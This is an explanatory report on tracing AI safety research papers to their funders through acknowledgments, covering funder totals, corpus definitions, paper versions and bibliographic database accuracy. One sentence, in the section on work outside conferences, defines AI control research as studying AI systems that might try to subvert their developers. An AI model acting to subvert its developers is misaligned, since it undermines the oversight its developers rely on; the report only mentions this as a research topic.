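# Attributing AI safety research papers to funders through their acknowledgments

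## What funding acknowledgments record and who funds AI safety research

A funding acknowledgment in a research paper names who supported the work with money or resources. It usually appears near the end, among thanks to colleagues. Researchers can link papers to the organisations that supported them, and sometimes to a single award, by collecting acknowledgments across a field. Bibliometricians, who study scientific publishing statistically, have done this for cancer research and nanotechnology. It is harder for AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, because much of the field's support comes from private philanthropists, company payrolls and donated computing time.

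*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) is a paper on alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act as people intend. It ends with an eight-sentence acknowledgment that contains all the usual parts.

| Part | In this paper |
|---|---|
| Funder | The Flemish Government; FWO, the Flemish research foundation; the European Union, through the European Research Council (ERC); the US National Science Foundation (NSF); Apple; the UK's Economic and Social Research Council (ESRC) |
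| Grant number | 101142229 for the ERC award, CAREER-1845852 and FAI-2040880 for the NSF, four project numbers for FWO |
| In-kind support | Credits from OpenAI for running its GPT-4o model |
| Personal thanks | Gretchen Krueger for discussions, Naomi Bashkansky for help with access to computing |
| Disclaimer | The views are the authors' own and not necessarily those of the EU or the ERC's executive agency |

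A funder is any organisation or person that gives money or resources for research, so both the NSF and OpenAI count here. OpenAI's contribution is in-kind support, which means resources in place of money, such as computing time or credits for using a company's models. A grant is a specific award from a funder to a recipient, with an amount and a date. Acknowledgments normally omit amounts and dates, as this one does, so a grant number is useful mainly for looking up the award in the funder's own records. The acknowledgment lists no grant number for the support from Apple or the ESRC.

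The ESRC funded one author through an intermediary, the Grand Union Doctoral Training Partnership. An intermediary is an organisation that receives money from a funder and passes it on as grants, stipends, salaries or compute. This author names both the funder and the intermediary, but acknowledgments often name only one.

Some funders supply the wording of acknowledgments. Leiden Madtrics' *To Count or not to Count*, a blog post from a research centre that maintains its own funding database, reproduces the sentence that the Dutch Research Council asks its grantees to use, with slots for the project's name and number. Where there is no template, authors choose their own wording, and the same funder appears under many names. A funder's name exactly as it appears in a paper is called a funder string. In *Coopshift* (2026), a paper on cooperation between language models, three authors thank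 Macroscopic Ventures and add its two former names, Polaris Ventures and the Center for Emerging Risk Research. They also thank "Jaan Tallinn's donor-advised fund at Founders Pledge", an account at a charity from which the donor recommends gifts. Tallinn also pays for much of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, so one person's money can appear under quite different funder strings.

### Named, paid, indispensable

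People who ask who funded a paper may want to know which funders the authors name, which funders paid for the work, or which papers would not exist without a given funder. An acknowledgment directly shows only the first.

A paper can acknowledge a funder that did not pay for the work, or omit one that did. *InT* (2026), a paper on training language models to reason better, credits a gift from Apple, a Schmidt Sciences fellowship and an Open Philanthropy grant on technical AI safety. The grant may have paid for this project, or for a person or a piece of equipment that the project shared, but the text does not specify which. A tally of "papers from safety grants" would include *InT* whether or not anyone regards it as safety research.

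*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) names no funder in its acknowledgments, although the authors' employer, Anthropic, is the obvious source of the money. It thanks members of the interpretability team at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and a list of outside readers. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) states that the work was done in the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS) Program, a training programme for safety researchers, and thanks twenty people, but does not mention who pays for MATS.

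Affiliations fill some of these gaps. The title page of *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, by Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), lists its authors at Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and three smaller organisations, which is decent evidence about who paid or hosted them. But an employer may itself depend on grants. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, secured funding commitments in 2025 from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and others, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Even if FAR.AI paid a researcher's salary, that does not show which of those donors paid for a particular paper.

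Attribution here means linking a paper to a funder or grant. The link does not by itself show that the paper exists because of the funder. Showing that would require a comparison with what the researchers would have done without the funding.

### Who wants to know

Funders have the most practical interest in tracing papers to grants. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research*, which closed in April 2025, set out 21 research areas and a budget of roughly $40 million over five months. Grants would typically run from $50,000 to $5 million, and staff described the call as partly an experiment to gauge demand for funding. Anyone reviewing such a call later will want to know which areas produced papers, but the variety of grants makes this difficult. Money for model credits may lead to one paper within months, while a start-up package for a new professor may support years of students'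 work, and a new organisation's papers may never name the funder that provided its seed money.

Researchers who map the field want the pattern across funders: who supports what, how concentrated the money is, which funders tend to appear together. They soon have to decide how to count. The acknowledgment in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) credits six sources of financial support for the paper as a whole:

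- the German research ministry
- a German cluster of excellence in machine learning
- Coefficient Giving
- Schmidt Sciences
- the Cooperative AI Foundation
- a research programme of the Canadian AI Safety Institute

The paper also acknowledges a fellowship for one author and computing time from several more bodies. Full counting credits every acknowledged funder with one whole paper, so these six would receive six credits in total. Fractional counting divides one credit among them, which gives each a sixth if the shares are equal. A funder that often co-funds papers will look much larger under full counting than under fractional counting.

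Readers looking for conflicts of interest may need to look beyond the acknowledgment. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) has a one-sentence acknowledgment that thanks unnamed individuals. The relevant information follows in a separate disclosure, which the research institute RAND requires: three authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing to AI laboratories and governments, and several of the paper's recommendations could expand the market for such services. A program that extracts only funders would miss this information.

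### From footnotes to full text

Using acknowledgments to trace research funding is much older than AI safety as a field. Before 1970, discussions of how money affected American social science relied mostly on sponsors' spending records. As Paul-Hus, Desrochers and Costas (2016) recount in *Characterization, description, and considerations for the use of funding acknowledgement data*, Crawford and Biderman then collected the funding sources listed in the first footnotes of more than 3,400 sociology papers. They found that between 1950 and 1968, a growing share of papers acknowledged financial support, from increasingly diverse sources.

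For a long time, researchers read acknowledgments by hand. Harter and Hooten examined 391 papers in 1992 and found no relationship between funding and citations. A British group built a database of biomedical papers with standardised funder names, which Lewison and Dawson used to analyse 122,000 UK papers in 1998. In 2004, Giles and Councill automatically extracted the names of funders, companies, universities and individuals from computer science papers in the CiteSeer digital library. Smirnova and Mayr (2022), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of Acknowledgement Texts in Web of Science*, describe that work and extend the approach to nearly 200,000 texts.

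In August 2008 Web of Science, a large commercial index of journals, began to store funders, grant numbers and the text of acknowledgments. Its stated purposes already included tracking the output of a funder or grant and identifying vested interests. Paul-Hus and colleagues cite a 2013 study of the Austrian Science Fund in which more than half of the fund's publications could be identified only through acknowledgments. They also cite the policy researcher John Rigby's caution that authors declare this information themselves and can leave out a funder or credit one that gave nothing.

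Now that databases index funding acknowledgments, the difficulty is matching funder names to organisations. In *Linking Global Science Funding to Research Publications*, Dalsgaard, Silva and Ai (2026) matched 1.9 million of the 7.4 million distinct funder strings in Web of Science to known organisations. Those matches cover 72% of all mentions, because the common strings are easier to match. They also report that OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research, took its funding data from publishers' metadata until 2025 and planned to start mining the full text of papers in 2026.

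A small team can now use a language model to read the full text of papers, find the acknowledgments and copy out the funders' names, even if no index covers the papers. Matching those names to organisations is a separate step. In early experiments, Dalsgaard and colleagues used language models to judge whether their pipeline's matches were correct, and the models tended to merge distinct organisations or give wrong answers confidently. The experiments did not test copying, and newer models may well judge matches better, but the results are a good reason to keep the two steps separate and check each one.

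The corpus is the set of papers that a count covers. The version of a conference paper also matters, because authors remove their names and acknowledgments for anonymous review and restore them in the camera-ready version, the final version of an accepted paper. Within a corpus, recall is the share of true paper-funder links that a method finds, and precision is the share of the links it reports that are true. Suppose the papers contain 60 true links and a program reports 50, of which 45 are correct. Its precision is 90% and its recall is 75%. A reader who sees only the 50 reported links can check the precision against those papers, but this doesn't reveal the 15 links that the program missed.

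### The funders in 2025 and 2026

The most convenient overview is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November 2026. Manifund is a funding platform and appears in its own list. The footnotes show that the amounts measure rather different things, although they look comparable.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026, expected | What lies behind the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B | 2025: public grants of two funds, one for AI and one for global catastrophic risks; 2026: all catastrophic risks |
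| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | Estimate; no public list of AI resilience grants |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | Mostly recommendations to donors; the 2026 target comes from a page no longer online |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | 2026: upper limit for all focus areas, which include animal welfare |
| Astralis Foundation | unknown | $100M | Target in a job posting |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | 2026: main round only; most grants, not all, concern AI |
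| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M | Expected total of a first round with no published results |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15M | $40M | 2025: estimate; 2026: private communication |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | 2026: estimate |
| BlueDot Impact | $0 | $11M | Extrapolation; includes biosecurity |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | unknown | about $10M | Estimate from a pledge of €50M over three to seven years |
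| Manifund | $6M | $8M | 2026: extrapolation from ten months |
| Transformative AI Fund | $1.2M | $4M | 2025: grants of its predecessor, the Long-Term Future Fund |

Coefficient Giving, whose main donors are Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, accounts for $409 million, over 70% of the total in the 2025 column. That figure is uncertain. The public grants database omits some very large awards, including $160 million to an organisation named Resolution. Coefficient also reports committing $351 million to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2025, more than the $324 million the database shows for its entire AI fund. A researcher who finds Coefficient in an acknowledgment may therefore not find the grant in the database.

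Adding up the rows can count the same dollar more than once, because some funders give money to others. Coefficient gave $25.6 million in 2025 to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that now makes its own grants. Moskovitz is also paying $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 main round. Most of the smaller funds are regranters, which take money from larger donors and pass it on, often quickly and in small amounts. Small and large grants look alike in an acknowledgment, although the 1,276 grants BlueDot had made by November 2026 averaged about $7,000 and Coefficient's 2025 grants averaged around $1.8 million.

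The figures also go out of date quickly. In July 2026, the version of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* on the forum LessWrong put Lightcone Commons' first round at around $20 million, less than half the November figure. Its compiler also observed that the big funders, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, have been in the field for a long time, and this has held up better. This helps attribution, because a short list of familiar names should identify much of the philanthropic funding, at least where authors mention it.

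The table leaves out governments, for which no comparable total exists. The UK AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a pooled fund of over £27 million to which philanthropies and companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, also contribute. Nobody has published how much each contributed. In the United States, the defence research agency DARPA and the NSF run AI Forge, which offers universities one-year awards of about $1.5 million. Much public money also comes through general science grants not labelled as safety funding. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* names five public funders and none of the philanthropies in the table.

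Companies give money, compute and staff time. In September 2026, the data company Mercor promised $5 million for safety research, and in October NVIDIA committed computing worth $250 million over five years to UK research on the safety and security of AI agents. The table doesn't include either sum or the salaries that AI companies pay their own safety researchers.

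## Choosing the papers and the version of each to read

Calculating the share of AI safety papers a funder supported requires first deciding which papers count as AI safety. The field has no peer-reviewed conference of its own (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*), so there is no obvious set of proceedings to download. Researchers have built their own corpora, which range from 80 papers to about 45,000.

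### Ways to build a corpus

The 80-paper corpus is a hand-built bibliography. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, looked for research that could help developers build AI systems unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or enable large-scale misuse. They searched the websites of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI by hand, and used a program to search arXiv, a server where researchers post papers before or alongside peer review. They judged each candidate by its title and abstract, and read further if they were unsure. An earlier version left out relevant papers because of a fault in their code. IAPS, the institute that published the study, also wrote a forum post about it, *Mapping technical safety research at AI companies*, where a reader reported in the comments that interpretability papers from Google DeepMind were missing.

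Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's corpus is larger, at 1,780 papers. They took 383 from an earlier review and gathered 1,397 more from 35 labs and other organisations and from individual researchers. They acknowledge the risk of selection bias, which is serious for a study of funding. Their list includes FAR.AI, which several philanthropies fund, so the corpus is more likely to include papers those philanthropies funded. A professor who works on a government grant and belongs to none of the listed organisations is easier to miss.

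A keyword search avoids choosing organisations in advance, but finds much irrelevant material. The earlier review, *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025), searched two journal indexes for papers that combined an AI term with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". It found 2,666 papers, and another 117 by following citations from 11 influential ones. It then removed papers that were not mainly about AI, did not give safety as a motivation, or applied only to one narrow domain, which left 383, about one in seven. Even then, the largest group of papers dealt with noise and outliers in data, a long-standing concern of ordinary machine learning. The search also missed most preprints and all forum posts.

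For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) had a language model check their keyword matches. They started with 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six universities. Roughly half matched the keywords, which included terms common in all sorts of machine-learning abstracts, such as "control", "testing" and "evaluation". The model rejected about two-thirds of the matches, leaving 1,178 papers.

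Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used the same two steps on 102,329 papers from 12 conferences and kept 6,442 on safety or ethics. They then used the keywords again to separate safety from ethics. This gave 2,874 papers with only safety terms and 609 with both kinds, so anyone using the corpus to count safety papers has to decide how to count the 609.

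A classifier can learn which papers count as AI safety research from examples that people have labelled. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project at Georgetown University, built one using a deliberately broad definition. ETO's *How we define AI safety tools* includes research on robustness (whether a system keeps working on unusual or hostile inputs), explainability and unwanted bias, but excludes research agendas and most policy work. Staff labelled 2,806 articles. A second person independently labelled 256 of these, and the two labels matched 75% of the time. According to ETO's *Documentation*, the classifier has a precision of 73.1% and a recall of 79.8%.

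ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* puts the resulting corpus at about 45,000 articles from 2018 to 2023, or 2% of all AI research. If the measured error rates hold for the whole corpus, about 33,000 of those articles are about AI safety, 12,000 are not, and the classifier missed another 8,000 that are. The total would then be close to the true figure of about 41,000, but a tally of acknowledgments would also count the funders of the 12,000 articles included by mistake. Precision may also be lower than measured, because ETO chose the labelled articles partly from venues where safety work was likely to appear. The corpus leaves out work published only in Chinese.

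Language models can now classify papers using a written definition, without thousands of labelled examples. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a 2026 LessWrong post, covers all 55,794 papers accepted at three large machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) from 2019 through ICML 2026. A language model from DeepSeek judged each paper by its title and abstract and classed 2,328 as safety papers. The post links to the model's reasoning for each of these, so readers can check individual decisions.

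Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, ran a similar process in two stages on 69,290 papers from ten conferences. The first stage erred towards inclusion and kept 3,172 possible safety papers. The second assessed how central safety was to each paper and confirmed 2,182. Silva and Oduro then repeated both stages on samples with a different model. The two models agreed 98% of the time on whether to keep a paper as safety or ethics. They agreed 85% of the time on whether the concern was central enough, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.46. A human reviewer agreed with the original model in 29 of 34 disagreements over this second question. This is somewhat reassuring, but the reviewer saw only disagreements and so could not have caught papers that both models misjudged.

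For a new funding study, the best way to choose papers is probably to have a language model apply a published definition of AI safety research. This can cover far more papers than a hand search, and it is better than a keyword search at distinguishing the meanings of words such as "alignment", which can also refer to lining up images. Someone should still read a random sample of both the accepted and the rejected papers.

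### How the boundary changes a funder's share

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a corpus based on a narrow definition of AI safety contains 1,000 papers, of which 100 acknowledge one philanthropy and 200 acknowledge a government grant. A second researcher uses a broader definition and adds 1,500 papers on robustness. Government grants funded many of these, but the philanthropy funded none.

| | Narrow corpus | Added robustness papers | Broad corpus |
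|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,500 |
| Naming the philanthropy | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Naming a government grant | 200 | 900 | 1,100 |
| Philanthropy's share | 10% | 0% | 4% |
| Government share | 20% | 60% | 44% |

The philanthropy supported the same 100 papers in both cases, but its share fell from 10% to 4%. A reader who saw only the percentages might think it had become a minor funder. Even if 30 of the robustness papers had named it, its share would have fallen to 5.2%, with 130 papers. A funder's share falls whenever the added papers name it at a lower rate than the original ones did.

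Existing corpora differ enough in what they count as safety to affect a funder's share. Silva and Oduro put generic robustness work in a separate class, and found that Roytburg and Miller's safety category was broader because it included robustness and explainability. Silva and Oduro also classed 1,778 papers on fairness and discrimination as ethics, many of which ETO's definition would count as safety because it covers unwanted bias. Adding all 1,778 to Silva and Oduro's 2,182 safety papers would give 3,960, and a funder named on none of the added papers would lose 45% of its share.

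What counts as a safety paper can also change over time. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains models on people's ratings of their answers, began as a safety technique and became a standard step in building chatbots. *A genealogy of AI safety* estimates that the number of RLHF papers on arXiv grew from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025. The three conferences in *How much of ML research is about AI safety* accepted only 744 safety papers in total in 2025. Counting every RLHF paper as alignment research would fill a preprint corpus with papers on ordinary product engineering and make the established safety funders appear to be in steep decline.

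No single definition of AI safety research suits every purpose. A philanthropy that wants to know how much of the research on catastrophic risk it funds needs a narrow definition, while a science ministry may reasonably want robustness included. A funding study should report counts as well as shares, ideally for both a narrow and a broad corpus. Researchers should also settle the definition before looking at the acknowledgments, because including a paper on the grounds that a safety philanthropy funded it would inflate that philanthropy's share.

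### Work that never reaches a conference

Conference proceedings are convenient because they list every accepted paper. But *How much of ML research is about AI safety* warns that a large part of safety work appears elsewhere, as workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts. Some topics are almost absent from conference papers. Only 9 of the 2,328 papers it covers concern control, the study of how to get useful work from AI systems that might be trying to subvert their developers. Silva and Oduro found 2 such papers among 2,182. Yet control is an active area at several of the largest AI companies and at the UK AI Security Institute.

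Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) gives a better idea of what is missing. It organises about 800 links to papers and posts by research agenda, and often names an agenda's funders. The reviewers went through the year's alignment papers on arXiv and all posts on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion, though they spent only about two hours on each entry and left out policy and misuse. One entry is the learning-theoretic agenda, which seeks a mathematical theory of intelligent agents and has an estimated three full-time workers. Its listed funders are the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Coefficient Giving and two British government bodies, and its listed outputs include a whole category of LessWrong posts. If we counted only conference papers, these funders would get little credit for that work.

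Nobody appears to have measured which funders are undercounted most when a corpus includes only conference papers. The most likely are philanthropies and regranters that support independent researchers, small non-profits and theoretical work, because these grantees have less reason than professors or doctoral students to submit to conferences. Such a corpus would miss the funding for two of the sources used here, because both came out as forum posts. A BlueDot Impact grant supported *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, and Coefficient Giving paid for Arb Research's review.

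Counting only conference papers also undercounts funders of policy research, since much of that research appears in institutes' reports. The conference post found just 26 papers on policy and governance. AI companies also publish a lot outside conferences. Arb Research observes that OpenAI's system cards, the long reports that accompany its new models, now contain much of the company's public safety work. Strauss and colleagues found no Anthropic papers in OpenAlex and had to collect them from the company's website.

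Roytburg and Miller excluded preprints partly because they had not passed peer review and partly to avoid counting the same work twice when a preprint also had a conference version. Merging the versions prevents the double counting. Forum posts are harder to deal with. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh left them out because they usually lack usable metadata, and a post may represent an afternoon's work or a year's. It makes sense to count posts and reports in separate columns, with their own funders, and not to add them to the papers.

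### Which copy to read

A conference paper can exist in four or five versions, which may not name the same funders. Authors often post a preprint first, sometimes before they have all their funding. The anonymous submission and the camera-ready version follow. After acceptance, authors may update the preprint, leave it unchanged, or post the anonymous file with their names added but no acknowledgments. A program that reads an anonymous submission will find no funder, even if the paper had one.

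The following rule avoids most of these problems:

1. Read the camera-ready version from the official proceedings.
2. If that version is unavailable, read the latest preprint, and record that the funders came from there.
3. For work that never went to a conference or journal, read the latest public version.
4. If another version names additional funders, list them separately and leave them out of the main count.

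The fourth step leaves some real information out of the main count because only some papers have several public versions. Combining the funders from all versions would give those papers more chances to have a funder identified than papers with only one. The separate list can still be used to estimate how much the camera-ready versions leave out.

Researchers should search the whole paper, including the footnotes, whichever version they use. Strauss and colleagues thank three foundations in a note on their title page, which a program searching only for an "Acknowledgments" heading would miss.

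Comparing titles is not enough to merge versions of a paper. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* could not retrieve the full text of 45 ICML papers from 2026 because their titles had changed significantly between the initial and camera-ready versions. The merging rule in ETO's *Documentation* is more robust. It treats two records as the same article if they match on at least two of title, abstract, reference list and DOI (the permanent identifier that publishers assign), or on one of these plus the year or the authors' surnames. It also merges records from the same year whose titles and abstracts are nearly identical. ETO first sets aside any record whose title, abstract or DOI occurs more than ten times, because such generic records cause false matches.

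When ETO merges versions of a paper, it keeps the earliest year and the most recent title, so a paper posted in 2024 and presented under a new name in 2025 would be listed under its new name and old year. That suits a history of ideas, but a yearly count of conference papers would then credit the funder in the wrong year. For a funding study, it is better to use the year of the version that supplied the acknowledgment, and to keep links to the other versions so that someone can undo a bad merge. A workshop paper that later became a conference paper should count once, under the conference version.

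Some papers will have no retrievable text. They should stay in the corpus under their own label, separate from papers that someone has read and found to name no funder. The conference post had text for 954 of its 999 safety papers from 2026. If 50 of those 954 (5.2%) named a particular funder, its true share of the 999 could be anything from 5.0% to 9.5%, depending on the 45 unread papers. The upper end is very unlikely, since every unread paper would have to name that funder, but publishing the number of unread papers lets readers work out the range.

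## Funding data from bibliographic databases

Reading the acknowledgments of thousands of papers is slow, but several databases already list funders for many of them. The quality of these lists depends on where each database gets its data and on the field. Most accuracy tests have used journal articles, so their results may not apply to AI safety research, much of which appears at conferences or as preprints.

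### How five databases find funders

Clarivate's Web of Science takes most of its funding data from acknowledgments. It stores the full text in one field and extracts lists of funders and grant numbers from it, so researchers can check the names against the authors' wording. Under the 2015 rules that Paul-Hus and colleagues describe, it indexed an acknowledgment only if the text was in English and mentioned funding. It had just begun to index acknowledgments from social science journals and left out those from arts and humanities journals. The share of its papers with funding text rose from 33% in 2009 to 55% in 2015, partly because indexing widened. *Discrepancies among Scopus and Web of Science, coverage of funding information* (Kokol, 2023) reports that in 2016 Web of Science also started adding grant data from Medline, a medical index, and Researchfish, a platform on which grantees report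 their results.

Scopus, owned by the publisher Elsevier, also extracts organisations from acknowledgments and matches them to a standard register of funders that Elsevier donated to Crossref. Dimensions, from the company Digital Science, combines text mining with publishers' records and funders' own databases. It also infers links between grants and papers. Outsiders cannot fully inspect its matching methods. Dalsgaard and colleagues put the number of distinct funders in Dimensions at fewer than 700.

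Crossref registers DOIs for publishers and relies on them for funding data rather than extracting it from papers. Since 2013, publishers have been able to submit a paper's funders and grant numbers along with its title and authors. If a publisher doesn't submit this information, the funding fields stay empty, and if a conference publishes papers without Crossref DOIs, Crossref has no record of them. Sorgatz and Schniedermann (2025) observe in *Coverage and Quality of OpenAlex Funding Data* that some large open-access publishers, including MDPI and Frontiers, stood out for not sharing their funding data this way.

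OpenAlex, which relied on Crossref until 2025, had the same gaps. Sorgatz and Schniedermann compared its August 2024 version with Web of Science and Scopus, using more than 28 million papers that all three contained. Only 40% of the papers with funding data in at least one database had any in OpenAlex. A study that used OpenAlex before its recent changes could therefore have missed most funded papers.

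### One acknowledgment in four databases

Leiden Madtrics' *Acknowledging the Difficulties* follows one acknowledgment from the *Journal of Molecular Biology* through four databases. The researchers, who worked mainly at Florida State University, thanked the American Heart Association for a numbered grant. They had also used the Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray facility, and wrote that the US Department of Energy supported its use under a numbered contract. They wrote the department's name in three parts, as "US Department of Energy, Basic Energy Sciences, Office of Science".

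| Database | Funders listed | Grant or contract number |
|---|---|---|
| Web of Science | US Department of Energy, Basic Energy Sciences, Office of Science (as one funder) | The energy contract |
| Scopus | US Department of Energy; Office of Science; Basic Energy Sciences; American Heart Association | The energy contract, under Office of Science |
| Dimensions | Office of Basic Energy Sciences; American Heart Association; Argonne National Laboratory | The heart grant |
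| Crossref | American Heart Association | The heart grant |

Web of Science and Crossref each list a different single funder. Scopus lists both real funders but counts the energy department as three separate funders. Dimensions lists both, plus Argonne National Laboratory, which hosts the X-ray source but doesn't appear in the acknowledgment. Full counting would give one, three or four credits for this paper, depending on the database.

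Part of the disagreement is about what should count as funding for a paper. The heart grant supported the research directly, while the energy contract paid for a facility that the researchers used. The same problem arises with AI papers when researchers use publicly funded computers. Dalsgaard and colleagues' own paper names one National Science Foundation grant that supported the work and five more that supported the national computing programme they used. A database that lists only grant numbers would not distinguish the first grant from the other five.

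### Tests against the papers themselves

Grassano, Rotolo and colleagues (2016) did the largest manual check of funding data in bibliographic databases, in *Funding Data from Publication Acknowledgements*. They read the acknowledgments, and any separate funding or disclosure sections, of 7,510 cancer papers from 2011 with at least one UK author. Of these papers, 3,914 (52%) named a funder. They compared their results with Web of Science, which contained 7,082 of the papers, and with the medical database MEDLINE/PubMed.

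Web of Science had funding data for 92.8% of the papers that named a funder, and 94.3% of the papers with funding data did name one. Grassano and colleagues call these figures recall and precision, but they count papers rather than paper-funder links. A paper with five funders counted as a success even if Web of Science listed only one of them.

The lists of funders were less accurate. Among papers with funding data in both sources, Web of Science listed too few funders for 10.5% and too many for 21.5%. This comparison used only the number of funders, so a list with a wrong name in place of a right one could still have counted as correct. MEDLINE/PubMed did much worse. It had funding data for only 42% of the papers that named a funder, and it recognised 17 distinct funders, compared with 2,549 in the hand check.

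Some of the extra funders in Web of Science were mistakes. One paper stated that the study had no funding, then named past supporters of a data provider and a university department. Web of Science listed all those organisations as the paper's funders. Other extras came from a difference in definitions, because Grassano and colleagues left out support that was not clearly financial. A study that counts in-kind support would accept some of them.

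Information can also go missing inside the database. *Funding Acknowledgments in the Web of Science* (Álvarez Bornstein, Morillo and Bordons, 2017) examined a random sample of Spanish articles from 2014 in eight subject areas. In 12% of them, some funding information in the stored text was missing from the fields for funders and grant numbers. Anyone with access to Web of Science should therefore search the stored text as well as the list of funders.

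Dalsgaard and colleagues tested individual links between articles and funders. They drew a random sample of 250 Web of Science articles and compared the funders named in each article's full text with those in the data. For OpenAlex and Dimensions, they used subsets of 100 articles.

| Database | Articles | Recall | Precision | Articles with every funder found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web of Science | 250 | 73% | 96% | 54% |
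| OpenAlex | 100 | 64% | 95% | 42% |
| Dimensions | 100 | 60% | 86% | 48% |

The main problem is missing funders. If Web of Science data link a paper to the NSF, the link is very probably right, but more than a quarter of the true links are absent. Some are lost in Dalsgaard and colleagues' procedure for matching names to organisations, so a researcher who works directly with the funder strings might recover more. Recall seems lowest for papers with many funders, since Web of Science's recall is 78% when averaged across papers but 73% when all links count equally. Missing funders also distort fractional counting for co-funded papers. If a database finds three of a paper's four funders, each of the three gets a third of the credit instead of a quarter, and the fourth gets none.

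These figures probably don't show how often funded papers have no funding data. OpenAlex had at least one correct funder for 95% of its 100 articles, while Sorgatz and Schniedermann found 40% coverage in a version about a year older, which is a large difference for versions so close in age. Article selection probably explains it, because Dalsgaard and colleagues limited the two subsets to articles with at least one associated funder. If so, the 64% measures how complete OpenAlex's list of funders is when it has one, and recall across all funded papers would be lower.

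Combining databases can help, but they often disagree. Web of Science and Scopus listed the same number of funders for fewer than half of the papers that Sorgatz and Schniedermann compared. Some of these differences must come from splitting one funder into several, as Scopus did with the energy department.

Web of Science and Scopus can report similar overall shares of funded articles but differ widely on individual journals and funders. In Kokol's study of 52 medical journals in 2021, the overall share was 36% in Web of Science and 35% in Scopus. For the journal *JAMA*, however, it was 14% in Web of Science and 44% in Scopus. The drug company Pfizer appeared as a funder 83 times in Web of Science and 654 times in Scopus. Kokol attributes such gaps mainly to how the databases acquire their data. Scopus may also count companies named in conflict-of-interest statements as funders, but checking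 that would require reading the articles. Such an error could greatly exaggerate the amount of AI research that companies fund.

### OpenAlex in 2026

OpenAlex has improved quickly, helped by a three-year, $3.6 million grant from Wellcome, a British health research charity. It began searching the full text of papers for funders and taking grant records directly from funders that publish them. By early 2026 it had extracted 27 million funder links from PDFs, according to the *OpenAlex 2026 Roadmap*.

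OpenAlex also gave grants, which it calls awards, their own records. OpenAlex's *Awards* reports about 17 million of them. A record can include the grant's title, amount, dates and lead researcher. One from the US National Institutes of Health may have all these details, while one from Crossref may have only a funder and a grant number. Some records list no papers, even though the grant produced some.

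On 18 June 2026, OpenAlex started taking funding links from DataCite, an organisation that registers DOIs for datasets and other research outputs. Datasets have no acknowledgments to search, so DataCite supplies 96% of the funder links that OpenAlex has for them. In an example from OpenAlex's *Who funded this dataset?*, the depositor of a database of mammal species had entered an NSF grant number. OpenAlex matched it to the NSF's record and added the project's title, lead researcher, amount ($1,130,504) and dates. This could be useful for safety benchmarks published as datasets, but few depositors fill in the field, and only about 1% of datasets published since 2015 have both a funder and a grant number.

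The share is higher for journal articles, at roughly 15% of those published in 2025, up from 6% for 2015, but most still have no link to a specific grant. Some had no grant, and some authors don't give the grant number, so not all the missing links are OpenAlex's errors. Still, OpenAlex identifies far fewer individual grants than a count of its funder links suggests.

*Funding metadata in OpenAlex* (Kramer and de Jonge, 2026) provides an independent check, using 5,004 publications that researchers had reported as results of funding from the Dutch Research Council. Every one should therefore have had a funder. The 2022 study that assembled this set, *The availability and completeness of open funder metadata*, found some funding information for 67% of the publications in Crossref, 78% in Scopus, 81% in Dimensions and 83% in Web of Science. By February 2026, OpenAlex had it for 78%. Coverage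 in the other databases may have improved since 2022.

The test counted a publication as covered if the database had any funding information for it, even if that information didn't name the Dutch council. This made a large difference in Crossref, which listed the council's name for only 53% of the publications. The share of correct links in OpenAlex may likewise be well below 78%.

The improvement also depended on where OpenAlex could get the text. It had processed 78% of the articles that were free on the publisher's website, but only 7% of those whose free copy was in a repository, and none behind a paywall. OpenAlex planned to work through its remaining PDFs during 2026, so these shares have probably risen.

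### Why AI safety is harder to cover

All the accuracy tests above used general samples, medical journals or national funders, and accuracy varies between fields. Grassano and colleagues cite a study of 117 papers from Dutch climate programmes in which Web of Science had the wrong list of funders for about half. In their own cancer sample, the figure was a third. Nobody seems to have published a similar test for AI safety papers, and there are several reasons to expect worse results.

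A database may lack the papers themselves. Miura (2025) reported on OpenAlex's user forum in November that about 24% of arXiv's computer science papers were missing from OpenAlex, mostly papers from 2007 to 2021. Miura suspects the cause is that arXiv started assigning DOIs late. The gap would distort a history of the field more than a count for 2025, because safety research has grown so much in recent years.

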